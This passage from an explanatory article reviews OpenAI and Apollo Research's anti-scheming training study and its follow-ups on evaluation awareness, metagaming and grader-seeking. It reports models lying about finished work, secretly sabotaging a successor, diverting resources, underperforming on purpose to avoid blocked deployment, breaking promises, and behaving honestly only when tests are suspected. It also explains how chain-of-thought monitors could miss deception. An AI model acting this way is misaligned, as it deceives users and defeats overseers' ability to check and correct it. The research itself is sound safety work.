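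This is probably the study's most important result for someone deciding whether to rely on the method. Users are most likely to encounter deception in the form of false claims of finished work, and after training the models still deceived in about one in seven of these chats. The thirtyfold figure comes from elaborate scenarios that most users will never encounter.

### What still went wrong

The remaining covert actions in the main suite fell into three groups. Most often, the model's reasoning showed no knowledge of the specification. Sometimes the model cited the correct rule and concluded that it must not lie, but then lied. Very rarely, it misquoted the rules or made up new ones, for example by asserting that the first principle allowed it to lie.

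The team was most puzzled by the cases in which the model reached the right conclusion and then ignored it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn doubted that a model could carry out a complicated hidden plan between its last written thought and its action. He thought it more plausible that training could give a model a simple reflex to write one thing and do the opposite. If so, monitors that check the chain of thought for bad intentions would miss it, because the written reasoning would look fine. The study did not establish whether this happened.

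The invented rules reminded Hobbhahn of motivated reasoning in people. Even before the anti-scheming training, o3's reasoning sometimes included the rule that it wasn't supposed to lie, followed by a justification for making an exception. He suspected that earlier training had rewarded this, because models finish more tasks when they rationalize their way past obstacles. The team had not studied the idea in detail.

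Apollo Research still found deception when it tested later OpenAI models. Its running list of findings, *Scheming research*, records that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, sometimes falsified data and pretended to have completed tasks. By March 2026, Apollo was reporting low rates of covert deception for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI changed many other things between these models, so their results are weak evidence of how well the 2025 method worked.

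### A model with a hidden goal

In the main experiment, the models had no settled goal that conflicted with honesty. To see how the anti-scheming training would affect a model that already had one, the team first trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, "GPT-5". The model never had access to the real GPT-5. The team used the name because o4-mini would find it believable.

The model learned the secret goal. In tests that gave it the chance, it diverted resources from GPT-5 to itself, or proposed safety requirements so strict that GPT-5 could never be released. It also became much more likely to act covertly in situations unrelated to GPT-5, so teaching it one secret goal had apparently made it more deceptive in general.

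The team then applied the usual anti-scheming training. The model became less inclined to sabotage GPT-5, and it tended to be open about it when it did. In some transcripts it announced the sabotage, carried it out, and then emailed people about it. Hobbhahn regarded this openness as progress, because developers can stop a model that tells them what it is doing. But Schoen, Nitishinskaya and their co-authors report that they still found cases of secret sabotage when they searched harder.

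This was a fairly easy test because the team had instilled the goal only shortly before, using deliberative alignment, the same method they then used to try to remove it. A goal that a model had developed over a long period of ordinary training might be harder to remove.

More importantly, the team never made any model resist the anti-scheming training. A model that understood the training's purpose could behave well until it ended and keep its goal. Hobbhahn called the study's version the easy case and contrasted it with earlier research on "sleeper agents", which studied models built to withstand safety training. The study therefore can't show whether the method would work where it is most needed, on a model that is already scheming.

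### Does it survive further training?

Developers rarely stop training a model after its safety training. They may go on to improve its programming skills, and customers may train it further for their own purposes. Additional training often weakens safety training, so the team measured how quickly this happened to theirs. They gave the o4-mini model that had completed anti-scheming training further reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, mostly on programming tasks. This used more than a hundred times as much computation as the anti-scheming training.

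Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The share of responses that cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. The model increasingly treated the rules as suggestions. In several transcripts, it acknowledged that covert action was bad but gave priority to finishing the task.

These figures also give a rough indication of whether the model behaved well only when it cited the rules. If it had returned to its original 8.7% rate of covert action whenever it didn't cite them, and never acted covertly when it did, its overall rate would have been about 1.6% before the extra training (8.7% of the 18.5% of responses without a citation) and 3.0% afterwards. The measured rates were much lower. Either the training had changed the model's habits even when it didn't mention the rules, or the model mostly left them out when there was little temptation to deceive. The published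 averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results suggest that the effect of anti-scheming training fades slowly, at least under this kind of programming practice. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and their co-authors advise developers to recheck a model after any later training. They also suggest that alternating safety training with capabilities training might preserve more of the effect, but they did not test this.

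## Did the training remove scheming, or teach models to behave when tested?

A model that has stopped scheming would get the same scores in the 2025 study as a model that schemes except when it recognises a test. OpenAI compares the problem to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence so well that he looks as lawful as an honest trader, and more successful.

The thirtyfold fall in covert actions could therefore mean that the models learned not to deceive people, or only that they learned to be honest when a situation looks like a test of honesty. Every anti-scheming task in the training was such a test, so training would have rewarded both habits, and either could have carried over to the 26 evaluations. But a model that is honest only in tests could still deceive its users.

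### How often did the models notice the tests?

The team counted the responses in which a model's chain of thought plainly stated that the scenario was a test of its alignment or honesty. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness. Vaguer remarks, such as that the scenario might be a simulation, did not count. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and their co-authors report these rates:

| Training | Before, or early in the run | After, or late in the run |
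|---|---|---|
| Anti-scheming training of o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Anti-scheming training of o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, no safety training | 2.0% | 20.6% |

The last row compares two checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. According to a later post on OpenAI's alignment blog, they come from o3's own training, before any safety training. Ordinary training on hard tasks therefore raised awareness far more than the anti-scheming training did.

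The finished o3 mentioned tests in only 2.3% of its responses, so most of these remarks disappeared between the late checkpoint and release. The model may have stopped suspecting tests or just stopped writing its suspicions down.

At least one later model mentioned tests much more often. In his October 2025 talk, Hobbhahn gave a rate of 54% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the strictest measure and 80% on a slightly looser one. He said that in the vast majority of cases the model began by reasoning that it was in a test, and that he could no longer trust its test results. When a model suspects a test almost every time, researchers have few responses without that suspicion to compare with the rest.

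### Does noticing a test make o3 more honest?

A simple comparison of responses with and without such remarks wouldn't settle this, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also differ in how tempting they make deception. The team therefore edited o3's reasoning. They took chains of thought that mentioned a test, removed the remarks, and had the model continue without them. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. They also inserted remarks about a test into reasoning that had none, and covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. (The transcript of Hobbhahn's talk labels the first pair of figures "eval awareness", evidently by mistake.)

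The edits show that recognising a test makes o3 less likely to deceive. They don't explain why the rate is still 18% when the reasoning mentions a test, a question Hobbhahn also raised. One reason may be that o3 is bad at guessing what a test is for. Apollo found that it often got the purpose or the desired behaviour wrong, and sometimes acted covertly even after guessing correctly. The model may also have suspected a test without writing it down, even before the team edited its reasoning. In that case, even the 24% understates how often it would deceive someone in a situation it took to be real.

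These remarks could explain at most part of the thirtyfold fall. After training, 4.5% of o3's responses mentioned a test. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in every one of them without the remark, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. The true contribution is probably much smaller. In the editing experiment, removing the remarks produced covert action in only another 11% of the edited responses. At that rate, the remarks would account for about half a point of o3's fall.

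This rough calculation supports Hobbhahn's view that awareness very likely can't explain the whole improvement, but it covers only the suspicions the models wrote down. OpenAI suggests that awareness may also help explain why deception fell by only about half in its test of realistic chats.

### A significant win or a small step?

OpenAI calls the reduction "a significant win". Hobbhahn agreed that such a large improvement on unfamiliar tests would be remarkable for an ordinary machine-learning problem. But he thought this was the wrong standard, because a scheming model may work against its own training. He called the result a "small step in the right direction" on an easy version of the problem.

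In Hobbhahn's hard version, the model is already highly aware of tests when the anti-scheming training begins. It recognises the training's purpose and gives the expected answers, which the training rewards. The 2025 study provides early support for this worry. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues noted in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that the study's training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

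Bronson Schoen, the study's first author, was harsher in a comment on the forum announcement. He informally presented the paper as showing that current techniques don't solve even the easy case, since some detectable covert actions remained. He was "very unenthusiastic" about attempts to rescue or slightly improve the technique the study tested. He also expected developers in practice to add a rule after each failed test, which this team had deliberately avoided doing.

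Another commenter was more encouraged. They had worried that the training would carry over from one high-pressure scenario to another, but not to a model that was really misaligned. The experiment with a model trained to sabotage GPT-5 partly eased that worry, and the improvement was larger than they would have predicted. A different commenter doubted that covert action was a good proxy for scheming. They asked why this was called anti-scheming training rather than anti-covert-action training, and how it would deal with a model that does nothing wrong until much later. Schoen replied that he didn't think the method could be adapted to real scheming.

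None of these people disputes the measured reduction, and OpenAI warns in the same announcement that the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people can't read. They differ mainly over how much reduction is enough. A thirtyfold reduction is valuable to a company that wants its product to lie less, but Schoen's standard of complete elimination makes more sense for a model that would look for the remaining gaps and use them.

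### Did the training teach models to deceive better?

Some press coverage went much further. Tangermann wrote in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, on the news site Futurism, that the team had been "unintentionally teaching the AI how to more effectively deceive humans". As evidence, Tangermann quotes OpenAI's warning that trying to train out scheming can teach a model to scheme more carefully.

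In OpenAI's announcement, that warning describes a risk that the team chose deliberative alignment to try to avoid, not something the study found. The study found that covert actions fell, and that the model with a hidden goal became more open about its sabotage. The rise in evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt the size of the improvement, but it doesn't show that the models became better at deception.

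The risk is real, however. Tangermann also mentions an OpenAI experiment from March 2025 in which researchers penalised models for cheating and the models became better at hiding it. The penalty applied to the models' written reasoning, so they stopped writing down their intentions but went on cheating. The reinforcement learning in the anti-scheming study used no such penalty, although the fine-tuning before it did train the reasoning directly.

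### Metagaming

In two follow-ups in 2026, Nitishinskaya looked for better ways to tell whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. Schoen and Nitishinskaya published the first on 16 March. They borrowed the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. For an AI model, it means reasoning about grading or oversight that is outside the scenario the model was given.

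The concept is broader than evaluation awareness. A model can reason about what a hidden grader wants without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use, and it can be wrong about all of these. In OpenAI's examples, models sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, which made it hard to tell what they believed about their situation.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya went back to the checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused training. Remarks about alignment tests had become more common on alignment evaluations but stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, while metagaming rose on both. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

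Incentives affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In a question-and-answer test, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and this reasoning increased during training. It did not increase in a version where a score *below* the threshold would block deployment.

More metagaming didn't reliably make the model behave better or worse. The rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of the scenarios. The two researchers found no sign of the villainous persona that other teams had produced by training models on bad behaviour, and the model rarely succeeded in cheating during training. They stress that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but they worry about it because a model has to be able to think about oversight before it can get around it.

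They then compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had since gone through OpenAI's ordinary alignment training. That training was separate from the 2025 anti-scheming training.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
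| Underperforming on a test, with no goal given | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On the coding task, alignment training barely changed metagaming. It may be easier for training to change a model's guess about what the grader rewards than to stop the model from guessing. If the new guess is right, training has no remaining error to correct.

In the log scenario, both the reasoning and the misconduct almost vanished, which looks like a success. The released o3 may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader while still acting on what it expects the grader to reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya said they were working on ways to distinguish these possibilities. In OpenAI's March 2025 experiment, training made a model's written reasoning less revealing, but it penalised the reasoning directly, and there is no evidence that o3's training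 did.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. After automated flagging, human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The samples came from more than one model, so the two rates can't be compared.

### Is metagaming a sound concept?

One critic argued in a 2026 essay that the definition of metagaming depends on where a task's writer thinks the scenario ends, which a model can't see because it receives only the text. Two people could write the same task, one wanting the model to think about how they will grade it and the other not. To find out which, the model has to reason about the writer, and that already counts as metagaming. The critic pointed to a published transcript in which the model faced a confusing question about whether a passage was part of its developers' oversight. Wondering who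 wrote such a question, and why, seemed a sensible response.

Schoen conceded that the concept was loose and needed a better definition. He said he had included that transcript to show how tangled the reasoning could get, and should have explained this in the post. But he thought other examples were much clearer, such as a model on a plain coding task that reasons about monitors nobody has mentioned. This seems a fair defence of the general trend, since ambiguous cases alone are unlikely to produce such a steady rise across so many scenarios, but it is less helpful for judging any single transcript.

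The critic also said that current models seldom try to please imaginary graders in everyday use, and suggested that they do so mainly when a task resembles a graded exercise. Schoen disagreed about everyday use, where he thinks models cheat on coding tasks fairly regularly. The critic did accept that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants.

### Does the model follow its developer or its grader?

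In the July follow-up, Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure this by changing the belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes too, so the result doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasons.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. The team instead fine-tuned the model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages written as though the preference were a known fact. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite facts. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a repeated step in the programming language Python) while the user prefers ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The team then gave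 both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the user doesn't) − (rate when the user prefers them and the grader doesn't)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 25%. The grader gap is 70 − 25 = 45 percentage points, so the model leans towards the grader. If it leaned towards the user, the rates might be 30% and 65%, for a gap of −35. The documents might also make list comprehensions more common by mentioning them so often. That would raise both rates by a similar amount, and the subtraction would remove most of that increase.

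The team applied the method to checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused training, using three coding-style choices. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents described a conflict between the user and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional EU law, the gaps stayed fairly flat. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to every authority in the documents.

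The same thing happened with honesty. In one scenario, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Højmark and colleagues report how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

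In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the large change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promises, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. A developer who saw only the 9% result would think the model was honest.

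The team checked the measure on models whose inclinations they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat its scoring system. This version's average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the cheating less deeply.

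The team also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. But one commenter pointed out that on three other coding evaluations, the version trained to please users showed almost no preference for them or leaned slightly towards the grader.

These checks make the measure believable for large differences, such as the one between the early and late checkpoints, but small ones are harder to interpret. One team member also expects that invented documents may stop working on more capable models, which could detect that the supposed facts don't fit with the rest of what they have learned.

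The measure doesn't show why a model wants its grader's approval. The model might value a high score for its own sake, or as a way to protect some other goal. One commenter thought the late o3 checkpoint probably wanted only the score, because a schemer would be unlikely to give itself away by following an obvious hint about how a task was scored. Schoen replied that "we can't tell what it is". The model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to hide such behaviour. He doubted, though, that this particular model was coherently pursuing a secret long-term goal.

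These checkpoints had not been through the anti-scheming training, so the results don't directly settle whether that training removed deception or taught o3 to recognise tests. They do show that the second possibility is realistic. By the end of its capabilities training, o3 already tended to do what it thought its grader rewarded, and anti-scheming training could have changed its beliefs about the grader without changing that tendency. Applying the paired-belief method to a model before and after anti-scheming training would test this much more directly than counting the model's remarks about evaluations.

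Even that test might miss some covert behaviour. The released o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose in the question-and-answer test where a high score would block its deployment. OpenAI reported that it seemed to do this at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or capabilities, and that the behaviour persisted across many variations of the test. A model that acted only to get its grader's approval would have no obvious reason to answer questions wrongly, unless it expected wrong answers to earn that approval.
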